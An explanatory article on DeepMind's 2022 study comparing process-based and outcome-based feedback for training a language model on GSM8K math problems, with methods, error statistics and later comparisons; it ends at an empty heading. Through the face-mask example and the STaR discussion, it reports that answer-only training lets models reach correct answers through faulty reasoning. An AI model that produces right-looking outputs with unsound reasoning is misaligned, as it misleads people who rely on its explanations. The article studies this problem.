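# DeepMind's 2022 comparison of process and outcome feedback on grade-school math

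## The question the study asked

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared two ways of training a language model to solve arithmetic word problems: with feedback on its final answers only, or with feedback on the steps of its solutions. In the simplest comparison, the model trained on final answers alone got 23.5% of answers wrong, and the model trained on the steps of worked solutions did about the same, at 22.3%. The difference was larger in the steps behind the correct answers, where human raters found a mistake in 19.8% of the first model's solutions and 11.4% of the second's, although the raters disagreed often enough to make both percentages rough.

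All nine authors did the work at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Jonathan Uesato, Nate Kushman and Ramana Kumar contributed equally; the others were Francis Song, Noah Siegel, Lisa Wang, Antonia Creswell, Geoffrey Irving and Irina Higgins. They released the full paper in November 2022 and presented a four-page version, *Solving Math Word Problems with Process-based and Outcome-based Feedback*, at MATH-AI, a workshop on mathematical reasoning at that year's NeurIPS conference. In the short version they wrote that feedback on steps might have several benefits, but they narrowed the question to mistakes in the working because people can measure those directly.

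### Models that show their working

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It writes passages by making this prediction repeatedly. Finetuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. In supervised finetuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example texts, such as solutions that people have written. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own attempts, each attempt receives a score, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

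By 2022 several groups had found that language models do better on reasoning problems when they write out intermediate steps. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues finetuned a model with 6 billion parameters to write a full solution before its answer, and it solved 20.6% of their test problems. A model of the same size finetuned to give only the answer solved 5.2%.

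Uesato and colleagues use "reasoning trace" to mean all the written steps, including the last one, which states the answer. They warn that a trace does not necessarily represent the network's internal reasoning, so their study measures the quality of the written explanation.

The DeepMind group set out to measure whether correcting a model's reasoning steps has any benefit over correcting only its final answer. The trainer has this choice only when the model writes out its steps, because a bare answer leaves nothing else to correct. Correcting the steps takes far more work, since somebody has to write or read them.

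### GSM8K

The problems came from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI published in October 2021. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic and requires nothing beyond early algebra, so a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve it. Contractors wrote the problems, sometimes starting from suggestions by the language model GPT-3. They also wrote a solution to each in ordinary sentences, with instructions to explain as much of their work as they could.

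*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of language models, reproduces one of the training problems. Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the task is to find how many she sold altogether. The human-written solution has two steps, 48 / 2 = 24 clips in May and 48 + 24 = 72 clips in both months, and then states the answer, 72.

Cobbe and colleagues checked the dataset by having different workers re-solve every problem, and they fixed or discarded those where the answers disagreed. When they checked a smaller subset again, answers still disagreed on 1.7% of the problems, which they took as an estimate of how many had serious errors or ambiguities. They acknowledged that subtler errors might be more common. An error rate that high would matter for a nearly perfect model, but it mattered little in 2022, when DeepMind's best model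 still got 12.7% of the final answers wrong.

GSM8K suits an experiment on feedback because its final answers are easier to grade than the steps leading to them. Every final answer is an integer, so a program can grade it by checking for an exact match. No program could reliably grade the steps, so Uesato and colleagues had to recruit people who could follow the mathematics. The dataset's human-written solutions spared them part of this expense by providing ready-made feedback on steps. They also chose GSM8K because research groups were already competing on it. They passed over other datasets with full reasoning traces because EntailmentBank and StrategyQA were much smaller, and the problems in ProofWriter and CLUTRR followed templates. They used only one dataset because training annotators for each new one would have been expensive, and they acknowledged that its limited scope prevented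 them from studying certain safety problems.

They set aside 256 of the original training problems as a validation set, for decisions such as when to stop training. That left 7,118 problems to train on, and they reported errors on the 1,319 test problems. (The two smaller sets add up to 7,374, a calculation from the paper's figures, while the public training set has 7,473 problems. The authors do not account for the missing 99, which are too few to affect the comparison.)

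GSM8K looked hard when it appeared. Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from their results and estimated that finetuning alone would need a model with 10^16 parameters to solve 80% of the test problems, tens of thousands of times more than the largest model they used. Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that frontier models have since passed 90%. The error rates from 2022 are therefore out of date, but researchers still use GSM8K to study which kind of feedback to give. For example, *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) tests whether models can find the earliest wrong step in 400 GSM8K solutions that people have already marked.

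### A right answer with a wrong step

Uesato and colleagues include an example problem about face masks. Tyrion changes his mask two times every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every two days? The answer is 2 × 3 × 2 = 12.

One of the study's models began correctly, with 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. In its next step it wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2, and gave 12 as its final answer. A teacher would have to read the working to catch the error in the second step, because the final answer matches the answer key.

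The authors call the example "lemon-picked", meaning that they deliberately chose a bad one, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur. It is also fairly mild, because multiplying by 2 was the right operation and only the sentence around it is nonsense. The solution still works for somebody who only wants the number, but it is useless or worse for a child who wants to know why the number is 12. The authors list education among the fields where an answer without an intelligible explanation may confuse more than it explains.

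The two kinds of feedback treat this solution differently:

- Outcome-based feedback is a training signal that depends only on whether the final answer is correct. The face-mask solution ends in 12, so it counts as a success, and training makes the whole text more probable, including the sentence about days.
- Process-based feedback is a training signal on the individual reasoning steps. It can take the form of written model solutions, which the model learns to imitate step by step, or of human judgements of each step that the model has written. A person judging the face-mask solution would accept the first step and reject the second.

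The model that produced the example started with five worked solutions in its prompt. After that, its training depended only on whether its final answers were right, so nothing in the training discouraged a senseless sentence if the final number was correct.

The authors count imitation of written solutions as process-based feedback, even though nobody inspects the model's own work, because a worked solution shows what each step should look like, while an answer key gives only the final answer. Process-based feedback also covers the final answer, since that is the last step. The two kinds of feedback are distinguished by where the signal comes from, not by the training algorithm. Reinforcement learning, for example, can reward individual steps. A person's marks on intermediate steps can also be outcome-based, if the person judges each step only by the eventual outcome rather than on its merits.

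Every model in the comparison writes out its steps, whichever kind of feedback it receives. Final-answer error is the share of test problems for which the chosen solution ends in the wrong answer, so it does not count a fault like the one in the face-mask solution. The authors therefore added a second measure, trace error, which is roughly the share of solutions with correct answers in which a human rater finds a serious mistake.

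### Where the question stood in 2022

The terms were already in use, notably in an essay of that year from the research organisation Ought, but Uesato and colleagues knew of no earlier empirical paper that discussed the distinction in those terms. Most comparisons had used algorithmic tasks such as sorting lists of numbers, where a program can generate the correct steps automatically. On these tasks, systems that learned to imitate each step of a procedure needed more supervision but generalised better than systems that learned from the final output. It was unclear whether this would carry over to problems in ordinary language, where people have to supply the steps.

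On GSM8K, the published training methods that went beyond imitation relied on the final answer. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from a finetuned model, labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the label. On a test problem, they again sampled 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier scored highest. This improved performance about as much as using a model 30 times larger. They noted that some solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning and were still labelled correct in the verifier's training data, but they did not measure how many.

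In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a model on its own reasoning. The model attempted each problem, and they finetuned the original model on the attempts that ended in the right answer, then repeated the cycle with the improved model. When the model got a problem wrong, they showed it the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led there, and added that reasoning to the training set without the hint. This raised a 6-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K from 3.1% to 10.7%. The DeepMind group later applied this procedure to a much larger model as their main example of outcome-based training.

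The STaR results gave mixed evidence about how such training affects the reasoning steps. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, Zelikman and colleagues found cases where the final answer was right but the reasoning was wrong. In some, the model merely asserted that its answer had the property the question asked for. They also found that sampling more varied attempts produced more right answers with wrong reasoning, and that training on these made the model worse. Yet when 20 crowdworkers ranked explanations for questions the model had answered correctly both before and after training, they were 30% more likely to rank the later explanations higher. This was a small test of which explanations people found more convincing, and each question had five options, so a random guess would be right a fifth of the time. Still, it shows that in 2022 nobody could assume that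 training on answers makes the reasoning worse. Zelikman and colleagues left open the problem of how to filter out bad reasoning when guesses are often right.

The nearest thing to a direct comparison was *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), which trained a version of GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web. The researchers first trained the model to imitate about 6,000 recorded sessions in which people searched, followed links and quoted passages. This is process-based in the DeepMind group's terms, because each command in a session is a step to copy. They then collected about 21,500 human comparisons between pairs of finished answers and used them to train a reward model, which estimates which answer people will prefer. When the reward model picked the best of 64 answers, people preferred the result to the imitation-only model's answer 68% of the time. Reinforcement learning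 against the same reward model gave 58%, and combining the two methods was little better than best-of-64 selection alone.

These figures suggest that adding feedback on finished answers can improve a model a good deal more than imitating steps alone. They don't show what such feedback does without imitation, because every WebGPT model that learned from finished answers had first learned to imitate the human sessions. The comparisons also rated whole answers, not each search or click, so they would have missed a poor route to a good answer.

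Uesato and colleagues filled both gaps. They trained some models on final answers without finetuning them on the human-written solutions, and trained others on those solutions from the start. They also paid people to read the steps that led both groups of models to correct answers.

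## How the models were trained and how their answers were chosen

Every model in DeepMind's comparison started from the same language model. The researchers either showed it five worked solutions or finetuned it on thousands, and in most cases then trained it further on its own solutions. At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions to every problem, and a fixed rule selected one of them.

### One base model, two starting points

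Uesato and colleagues took their base model from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). Hoffmann's team had trained more than 400 models to find the best balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from, for a given amount of computing. They concluded that the large models of the time were too big for their training data. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It beat Gopher, a model four times its size trained with the same amount of computing, on nearly every task they tried.

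Chinchilla was a strong general model in 2022, but it was not specialised for mathematics. With five examples in the prompt and a vote among its sampled answers, it got 41.5% of the GSM8K test answers wrong. OpenAI's Codex, which Uesato and colleagues describe as better suited to mathematics, got 23.3% wrong with few-shot prompting. Chinchilla also had little training by later standards. According to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Meta reportedly trained Llama 3 70B, a model of the same size, on 15 trillion tokens.

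The few-shot model is this base model with its parameters unchanged. The researchers picked five training problems at random and put them, with their human-written solutions, before each new problem in the prompt. The model then continued the pattern by writing a solution to the new problem.

The SFT model learned from all the written solutions in the training set. For a problem x with a written solution made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, supervised finetuning adjusts the parameters to maximise

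Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

which means giving each token of the human solution as high a probability as possible, given the problem and the tokens before it. The researchers used batches of 256 solutions and stopped after 70 updates, when the model's predictions on the validation problems began to get worse. They describe this as slightly more than two passes over the training set. (A calculation from their figures gives about 2.5.)

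Such a short training run helps when a rule will later choose among many samples. Cobbe and colleagues finetuned a smaller model for 100 passes and found that its single best guess kept improving for almost the whole run. But the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 guesses peaked within the first few passes and then fell sharply, because the model became overconfident and its guesses grew too similar.

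The DeepMind models could also use a calculator. The GSM8K solutions mark their arithmetic with a special notation, and when a model writes a calculation in that notation, a program fills in the result. This prevents many arithmetic errors, which Cobbe and colleagues had found to be common even in large models, but it does not help when a model chooses the wrong calculation.

### Expert iteration

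All the reinforcement learning in the study used expert iteration, a method that Anthony, Tian and Barber introduced for the board game Hex in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). A neural network, the "apprentice", proposed moves quickly, and a slower search program, the "expert", used those proposals to look ahead and find better moves. The apprentice then learned to imitate the expert's moves, which improved the next search.

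For word problems, the DeepMind researchers replaced the search with repeated sampling and a filter. The model that writes the solutions is the "policy", in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, and each round improves it in three steps:

1. The current policy writes K = 96 solutions to each training problem. (One variant samples 96 candidates for each step instead.)
2. A filter keeps the better ones.
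3. The researchers finetune a model to imitate what the filter kept, with the same settings as in SFT. This model becomes the policy for the next round.

DeepMind ran five rounds. The filter determines which kind of feedback the policy receives, because the third step just trains the policy to imitate whatever the filter kept.

Later studies have reached different conclusions about how well expert iteration performs against PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that updates the model continually as it produces new attempts. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), expert iteration gave the best accuracy on GSM8K, though it used about ten times as many samples as PPO. In *Echo Chamber* (2025), which used much smaller models, expert iteration consistently did worse than PPO. One model reached 60% on the GSM8K test after PPO but stayed below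 45% after three rounds of expert iteration. The number of attempts at test time may matter too. In *ProofOptimizer* (2025), where the task was to shorten formal proofs, continual reinforcement learning gave strong results with one attempt, and expert iteration did so with 32. DeepMind's use of 96 samples per problem is closer to the 32-attempt setting, but its study has no PPO run for comparison.

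### Filtering by the final answer

In Final-Answer RL, the filter is the answer key: only solutions with the correct final answer pass. Uesato and colleagues ran it differently from each starting point:

- From the few-shot model, they kept every solution with the correct final answer. In each round they went back to the base model and finetuned it on that round's solutions only.
- From the SFT model, they kept one correct solution per problem, chosen at random. In each round they went back to the SFT model and finetuned it on the solutions from all rounds so far.

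DeepMind discarded the few-shot model's early solutions so that later policies would not imitate their many faulty steps. This probably helped the outcome-based model in the comparison of reasoning steps.

The two versions also produce very different amounts of training text. With 7,118 problems and 96 samples each, the policy generates 683,328 solutions in a round. A single sample from the few-shot model solves 22.3% of the test problems, so if the training problems are about as hard, the filter would keep about 150,000 solutions in the first round. From the SFT model it keeps at most 7,118 a round. These totals are calculated from the paper's figures. Keeping every correct solution favours easy problems, since a problem that the policy solves 90 times contributes 90 solutions and one it solves twice contributes two.

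Zelikman and colleagues, whose STaR method Final-Answer RL follows, showed why this filtering amounts to reinforcement learning. Suppose that a solution earns a reward of 1 if its final answer ŷ equals the correct answer y, and 0 otherwise. The direction in which to change the model's parameters so as to raise the total expected reward J is then

∇J = Σᵢ E[ 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) · ∇ log p(r̂ᵢ, ŷᵢ | xᵢ) ],

where xᵢ is a problem, r̂ᵢ is the working that the model wrote for it, and 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) is the reward. Solutions with wrong answers drop out of the sum because their reward is zero, just as they drop out of the filtered training set. For the rest, the formula raises the probability of the working and the answer together, whatever the quality of the working.

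Final-Answer RL relies on right answers usually coming from right reasoning. *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (2023) accepts this assumption for arithmetic but rejects it for most logical reasoning tasks, where a model can often guess. In one of its experiments on logic problems, a tool certified solutions whose reasoning was valid. One round of training on all the tool-assisted solutions with correct answers raised accuracy from 72% to 80%, while training only on certified solutions raised it to as much as 86%. Grade-school arithmetic suits Final-Answer RL because a wrong step usually makes the integer answer wrong.

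DeepMind's version still differs from STaR in a way that could let more bad reasoning through. Zelikman and colleagues took the model's most probable solution to each problem, whereas the DeepMind researchers took 96 varied samples and describe no hints. Variety depends on a setting called temperature. At 0 the model always picks the most probable next token, and higher values make less probable tokens more common. Zelikman and colleagues saw harm from more varied attempts at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7, and on addition problems the working gradually became meaningless. Their model was less than a tenth the size of DeepMind's, so the problem may have been milder here, but this way of sampling, rather than answer-only feedback itself, could have caused some of the outcome-based model's faulty steps.

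The few-shot branch used no written GSM8K solutions except the five examples in the prompt, no human judgements of steps, and no model trained on either. The few-shot model with Final-Answer RL therefore represents almost purely outcome-based feedback, though the five examples still show it what a solution should look like.

### Choosing one solution out of 96

At test time, the researchers sampled 96 full solutions to each problem at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. They then needed a rule for choosing one.

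When DeepMind's researchers had no reward model, they used majority voting, a method from Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. It finds the most common final answer among the samples and returns a random sample that ends in that answer. Wang and colleagues reasoned that several correct routes often lead to the one right answer, while mistaken routes tend to lead to different answers. With 40 samples, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. For DeepMind's few-shot model, voting among 96 samples reduced the share of wrong answers to 41.5%, from 77.7% with a single random sample.

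Voting fails when most of the samples share the same mistake. A reward model can help here, because it estimates the probability that each solution is correct. The study has two kinds: the ORM learned from whether sampled solutions reached the right answer, and the PRM from expert labels on their steps. With either one, the researchers used a weighted vote from Li, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier*. If y₁ to y₉₆ are the samples and rm_prob(yᵢ) is the reward model's probability for sample yᵢ, the chosen answer is

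f* = argmax over f of Σ rm_prob(yᵢ), summed over the samples yᵢ that end in f.

For each final answer, the rule adds up the probabilities of the samples that end in it, then picks the answer with the largest total, f*. It returns the sample with the highest probability among those that end in f*.

The two rules can disagree. Take the face-mask problem again, where the right answer for two days is 12. Suppose that a model writes five solutions, with these invented reward-model probabilities:

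| Solution | Working | Final answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stops after one day | 6 | 0.2 |
| B | Stops after one day | 6 | 0.1 |
| C | Stops after one day | 6 | 0.1 |
| D | Correct throughout | 12 | 0.9 |
| E | Includes "there are 2 days in a day" | 12 | 0.4 |

Majority voting chooses 6, by three votes to two, and returns A, B or C at random. In the weighted vote, 6 has a total of 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4 and 12 has 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3, so the rule chooses 12 and returns D.

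A simpler rule would return the highest-scoring sample, as Cobbe and colleagues did in their main experiments. Adding up the probabilities gives some protection against a single bad score. If the reward model had mistakenly given A a probability of 0.95, the simpler rule would return A's wrong answer, but the weighted vote would still choose 12, by 1.3 to 1.15.

Li and colleagues compared all three rules on GSM8K. With OpenAI's code-davinci-002 model, majority voting solved 80.0% of the problems, the top-scoring sample 65.9% and the weighted vote 82.3%. With the older davinci model, the figures were 21.3%, 27.0% and 30.6%. The weighted vote was best with both models, but majority voting came second with code-davinci-002 and last with davinci. In DeepMind's experiments, the weighted vote had a smaller advantage over the top-scoring sample, about one percentage point with the SFT model and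 slightly more after reinforcement learning.

The researchers also tried using the reward model after every step, keeping the best of several candidate steps and continuing from there. This increased final-answer error by one to two points. When the first author examined cases where this method failed, he often found that all the candidates for a step made the same mistake, so the reward model had no good option to choose.

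Both voting rules require checking whether two final answers are the same, which is easy with integers but would not work for essays or advice.

The selection rule also affects how reasoning is measured. In the example, a majority vote that had settled on 12 would return D or E with equal chance, so a human rater might see E's nonsense about days. The weighted vote returns D. A reward model can therefore reduce the reasoning errors that raters find in solutions with correct final answers, even when it doesn't change the final answer and the policy has had no further training.

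### What people supplied to each system

Uesato and colleagues treat process-based and outcome-based approaches as the ends of a scale. They put Final-Answer RL from the few-shot model at the outcome end and SFT at the process end. The other Final-Answer RL system falls between these, as do three systems that use a reward model as the filter: ORM-RL from either starting point, and PRM-RL. The authors rank systems only within smaller groups, so the order of the middle rows below is approximate.

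| System, from most outcome-based to most process-based | Written solutions | Separate use of final answers | Expert labels on the model's steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot + Final-Answer RL | 5, in the prompt | As the filter | None |
| Few-shot + ORM-RL | 5, in the prompt | To train the ORM | None |
| SFT + Final-Answer RL | 7,118 | As the filter | None |
| SFT + ORM-RL | 7,118 | To train the ORM | None |
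| SFT + PRM-RL | 7,118 | To train the ORM from which the PRM started | On 1,560 solutions |
| SFT | 7,118 | None | None |

Reranking any of these systems' answers with a reward model adds the human input used to train that reward model. For example, an SFT model with ORM reranking also benefits from the answer key, because the ORM was trained using it.

The study used two forms of process-based feedback, written solutions and expert labels. A written solution gives the model a good example to copy but doesn't show which mistakes the model tends to make, while an expert label marks where the model's own solution goes wrong without supplying a better step. The SFT model received only written solutions, so its results don't measure the value of expert labels, which were used to train the PRM.

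The amount of human input also differs. DeepMind estimates that a final answer takes one to four tokens per problem, while a written solution takes hundreds. The models were also trained differently: the SFT model learned from human-written solutions in one short run, while the outcome-based model learned over five rounds from solutions it generated itself. Comparing the two therefore means comparing whole training methods, which differ in more than the kind of feedback.

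### Picking the best of five rounds

Each run of expert iteration produced five models, one per round, and the researchers reported the one with the lowest final-answer error on the test set. Selecting on the test set makes the reported result look better than it should, because the model is chosen partly by luck on those problems. The researchers had a validation set for such decisions, but it had only 256 problems and would have given noisier estimates.

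With 1,319 test problems and an error rate near 23.5%, the measured rate has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. If five equally good models varied independently by that much, the best would look about 1.4 points better than the average by chance. The real gap is probably smaller, because all five models answered the same problems and so shared much of the chance variation.

The SFT model had no such advantage, because the researchers used its validation loss to decide when to stop training. The choice of round therefore slightly favours reinforcement learning in every comparison with SFT. That choice also ignored the reasoning steps, so the model from an earlier or later round may have reasoned better than the one the human raters evaluated.

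## Final-answer error under the two kinds of feedback

Despite that advantage, the model trained on final answers made slightly more errors than the model trained on written solutions. With majority voting, the few-shot model with Final-Answer RL got 23.5% of the 1,319 test problems wrong, and the SFT model got 22.3% wrong. With ORM reranking, the figures were 16.6% and 14.8%. Uesato and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of feedback lead to similar final-answer error.

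With majority voting, the few-shot model got 41.5% of problems wrong without further training. Training on either final answers or written solutions removed almost half of these errors. Combining the two reduced error only slightly further. Adding Final-Answer RL to SFT lowered it from 22.3% to 20.2% with voting, and from 14.8% to 14.2% with ORM reranking.

The best systems also used a reward model to select the solutions that the policy learned from. SFT with ORM-RL had a final-answer error of 12.7% and SFT with PRM-RL had 12.9%, a difference of about three problems. The few-shot model with ORM-RL had an error of 13.8%. The best earlier result on GSM8K, from a Codex model with a verifier, was 16.8%.

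### How much of the gap could be chance

Each error rate depends partly on which problems happened to be in the test set. The standard error, which is the typical size of this chance variation, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for an error rate p on n problems. With 1,319 problems, it is between 1.0 and 1.2 percentage points for each of the four error rates in the main comparison. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's error rates, assuming the two models' results are independent.

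| Selection rule | Few-shot + Final-Answer RL | SFT | Gap | Standard error of the gap | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 23.5% | 22.3% | 1.2 points | 1.6 points | −2.0 to 4.4 |
| ORM reranking | 16.6% | 14.8% | 1.8 points | 1.4 points | −1.0 to 4.6 |

Neither gap is clearly larger than chance would produce, but the two methods may still differ. With majority voting, the data are consistent with the outcome-based model being anywhere from two points better than SFT to four points worse. Both gaps favour SFT, but their agreement adds little evidence because both rows compare the same two policies on the same problems.

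A more sensitive test would compare the models problem by problem. It would use only the problems that exactly one model solves, because the rest don't show which model is better. With ORM reranking, the SFT model solved about 24 more problems than the outcome-based model. If the two models differed on 100 problems, the split would be 62 to 38, and two equally good models would produce a split that uneven only about 2% of the time. If they differed on 300 problems, the split would be 162 to 138, which could easily be luck. Uesato and colleagues published only the totals, so readers cannot run this test. They also don't estimate how much each figure would change if they retrained the model.

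### One solution or 96

The rule for choosing an answer affected the error rate far more than the kind of feedback did. Uesato and colleagues compared the two voting rules with greedy decoding, in which the model writes a single solution at temperature 0. The table shows the percentage of final answers that were wrong. Its last column, calculated from the paper's figures, shows how much the error rate fell from greedy decoding to the reward-weighted vote.

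| System | Greedy | Majority vote | Reward-weighted vote | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot | 54.3 | 41.4 | 27.8 | 26.5 |
| Few-shot + Final-Answer RL | 36.4 | 23.8 | 16.6 | 19.8 |
| Few-shot + ORM-RL | 31.5 | 18.8 | 13.8 | 17.7 |
| SFT | 41.1 | 22.3 | 14.1 | 27.0 |
| SFT + Final-Answer RL | 35.0 | 20.2 | 14.2 | 20.8 |
| SFT + ORM-RL | 31.2 | 17.8 | 12.7 | 18.5 |
| SFT + PRM-RL | 34.4 | 17.6 | 12.9 | 21.5 |

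(Two majority-vote figures differ slightly from the 41.5% and 23.5% in the paper's main results. The SFT model's 14.1% matches the main result for PRM reranking, not the 14.8% for the ORM.)

Switching from greedy decoding to the reward-weighted vote cut the SFT model's error by 27 points, more than twenty times the 1.2-point gap between the two kinds of feedback. With greedy decoding, which produces one solution per problem, the order reversed and the outcome-based model did better. It got 36.4% of problems wrong, compared with 41.1% for the SFT model, a gap of about two and a half standard errors (calculated from the paper's figures). The finding that the two kinds of feedback produce similar error rates therefore applies to systems that choose among 96 solutions.

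This is probably because reinforcement learning and voting correct some of the same errors. Final-Answer RL makes the model more likely to write correct solutions that it could already find some of the time, and a good vote among 96 samples can pick out many of those solutions without further training. Consistent with this, adding Final-Answer RL to the SFT model cut its greedy error by six points but left its reward-weighted error almost unchanged.

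The researchers also let both models decline to answer some questions, discarding the 30% of answers with the lowest reward-model scores. This reduced error about fivefold for the SFT model (from 14.1% to 2.7% with PRM reranking) but only about threefold for the few-shot model with Final-Answer RL. With ORM reranking, these reductions imply error rates on the remaining questions of roughly 3% for the SFT model and 5.5% for the few-shot model, calculated from rounded figures. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a reward model can estimate its confidence better when the steps are more reliable, but they did not test this explanation.

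### The cost of the labels

Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome-based feedback where a correct final answer is enough, because it produces about the same final-answer error as process-based feedback with less labeling. At one to four tokens each, the final answers to all 7,118 training problems total at most about 28,000 tokens. Written solutions would total about 1.4 million tokens if each took 200, an assumed figure within the "hundreds" that DeepMind reports.

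Counting tokens exaggerates the saving, however, because somebody still has to solve each problem to know its answer, even if they write down only a number. Outcome-based feedback also saved human writing partly by using much more computer time. Over five rounds, the policy generated about 3.4 million solutions (calculated from the paper's figures), whereas the SFT model learned from ready-made ones in a single short run.

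### A test on unfamiliar problems

Models with similar error on GSM8K might still have learned different things, which unfamiliar problems could reveal. The researchers tested several of their models, without further training, on pre-algebra problems from MATH, a harder dataset of competition problems. They left out problems with diagrams, which reduced the set from 871 to 633, and converted the most common mathematical notation to plain text.

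One problem describes a game with a spinner numbered from 1 to 20. After each spin, the players make a new spinner with all the factors of the number spun, except the number itself, and the game ends when no factors remain. If the first spin is 20, the largest possible number of spins is 4, for example 20, 10, 2, 1. Finding this answer means comparing several sequences, which is rather different from the short chains of arithmetic in GSM8K.

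All the models did badly, with errors between 63.2% and 67.7%. With majority voting, the few-shot model with Final-Answer RL got 65.7% wrong and the SFT model 67.6%, the reverse of their order on GSM8K. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.9 points (again a calculation), so this gap could also easily be due to chance. Uesato and colleagues saw no trend by type of supervision, but the test was too small to detect anything except a large difference.

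The reward models helped much less on the MATH pre-algebra problems than on GSM8K, where ORM reranking had removed a third of the SFT model's errors. ORM reranking lowered the MATH error only to 65.4%, and PRM reranking left it at 67.7%. Google's Minerva, a much larger model with more mathematical training, got 29% of the same questions wrong, so the base model and its training data mattered far more here than the kind of feedback.

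### Later comparisons

Two papers from 2023 report a narrower comparison, in which the policy is fixed and only the feedback used to train the reward model that chooses among its solutions varies. DeepMind's closest equivalent is reranking the SFT model's solutions, which gave a final-answer error of 14.8% with the ORM and 14.1% with the PRM, a difference of about nine problems.

One of these later comparisons, *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Gao and Wang, 2023), also used GSM8K. Yu, Gao and Wang sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They trained two reward models on the same 747,300 solutions, one using labels for whether the final answer was right and the other using step labels from GPT-4. When the reward models chose among 20 complete solutions, the one trained on step labels was slightly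 better, at 66.4% correct against 65.5%. With 100 solutions to choose from, the one trained on answer labels was better, at 71.9% against 70.8%. The answer labels required 7,473 annotations and the step labels 2,619,923, about 350 times as many.

Yu and colleagues also found a reason why the two kinds of feedback might agree on this dataset. A step can be correct without helping to solve the problem. In the Game of 24, where players combine four numbers to make 24, labels for "correct" steps matched labels for "correct and helpful" steps only 56.9% of the time, compared with 98.6% on GSM8K. Because a correct step in a grade-school problem is nearly always useful, a reward model can learn much the same thing from steps as from answers.

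OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a clear advantage for step labels on harder problems. The researchers sampled 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems from a GPT-4 model and used a reward model to choose one. Their process reward model (PRM), trained on about 800,000 human step labels, chose a correct answer to 78.2% of the problems. Their outcome reward model (ORM) did only slightly better than majority voting, even though it was trained on roughly ten times as many solutions as the PRM. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the PRM's choices were right 72.9% of the time and the ORM's 63.8%.

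Those two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the researchers ran a controlled version with smaller models. They used the large PRM instead of humans to label the solutions, and trained every small reward model on the same solutions, changing only the labels. Step labels gave better results at every size of training set, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. This held even when the outcome labels also came from the large PRM, which passed a solution only if it found no mistake in any step. The advantage therefore did not come only from removing solutions that reached the right answer by bad reasoning. OpenAI's team also drew a safety argument from these results.

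Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI attribute the difference between their result and DeepMind's mainly to the amount of step feedback. In their controlled experiment, a small amount of step feedback performed about as well as a large amount of outcome feedback, and they think the same happened in DeepMind's comparison. DeepMind's PRM learned from 1,560 labelled solutions, while its ORM learned from 96 samples for every training problem. OpenAI's PRM had about 75,000 labelled solutions, roughly 48 times as many, and at that scale step feedback clearly did better than outcome feedback. Lightman and colleagues also used a stronger model and harder problems, but they found the same advantage with small models, so they do not think a large model is necessary.

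A shortage of step labels could explain the reward models' results, but not DeepMind's main comparison, between SFT and Final-Answer RL, because the process-based model there had a written solution to every training problem. The number of labels may not fully explain the reward models' results either. Yu and colleagues had more step labels than OpenAI and still found no consistent advantage from them on GSM8K, although their labels came from GPT-4 and contained some errors.

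Problem difficulty probably matters too. Lightman and colleagues point out that most attempts at a hard problem contain a mistake somewhere, so knowing that an attempt failed gives the reward model little information. A step label also shows where the attempt went wrong. A short GSM8K solution has fewer places where the mistake could be.

The size of the policy may also matter. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a model of only 0.5 billion parameters on GSM8K with reinforcement learning. They rewarded one version for correct final answers and the other for the share of its steps whose results matched the written solution. The version with step rewards solved 63.73% of the test problems, and the version with answer rewards solved 53.75%.

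That ten-point gap is too large to be sampling error on 1,319 problems, but Palandye and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the gap could come from variation between training runs. Their results for mixed rewards are also uneven. A reward with 90% of its weight on the answer and 10% on the steps gave 49.3%, worse than rewarding only the answer or only the steps.

There is good reason to expect a small model to benefit from feedback on steps. The training algorithm compared five attempts at each problem and learned from the differences in their rewards. When all five final answers are wrong, the answer rewards are all zero and the model learns nothing from them, but the better attempts can still earn higher step rewards. DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model had 96 attempts at each problem, which gave it many more chances to find a correct answer.

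### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

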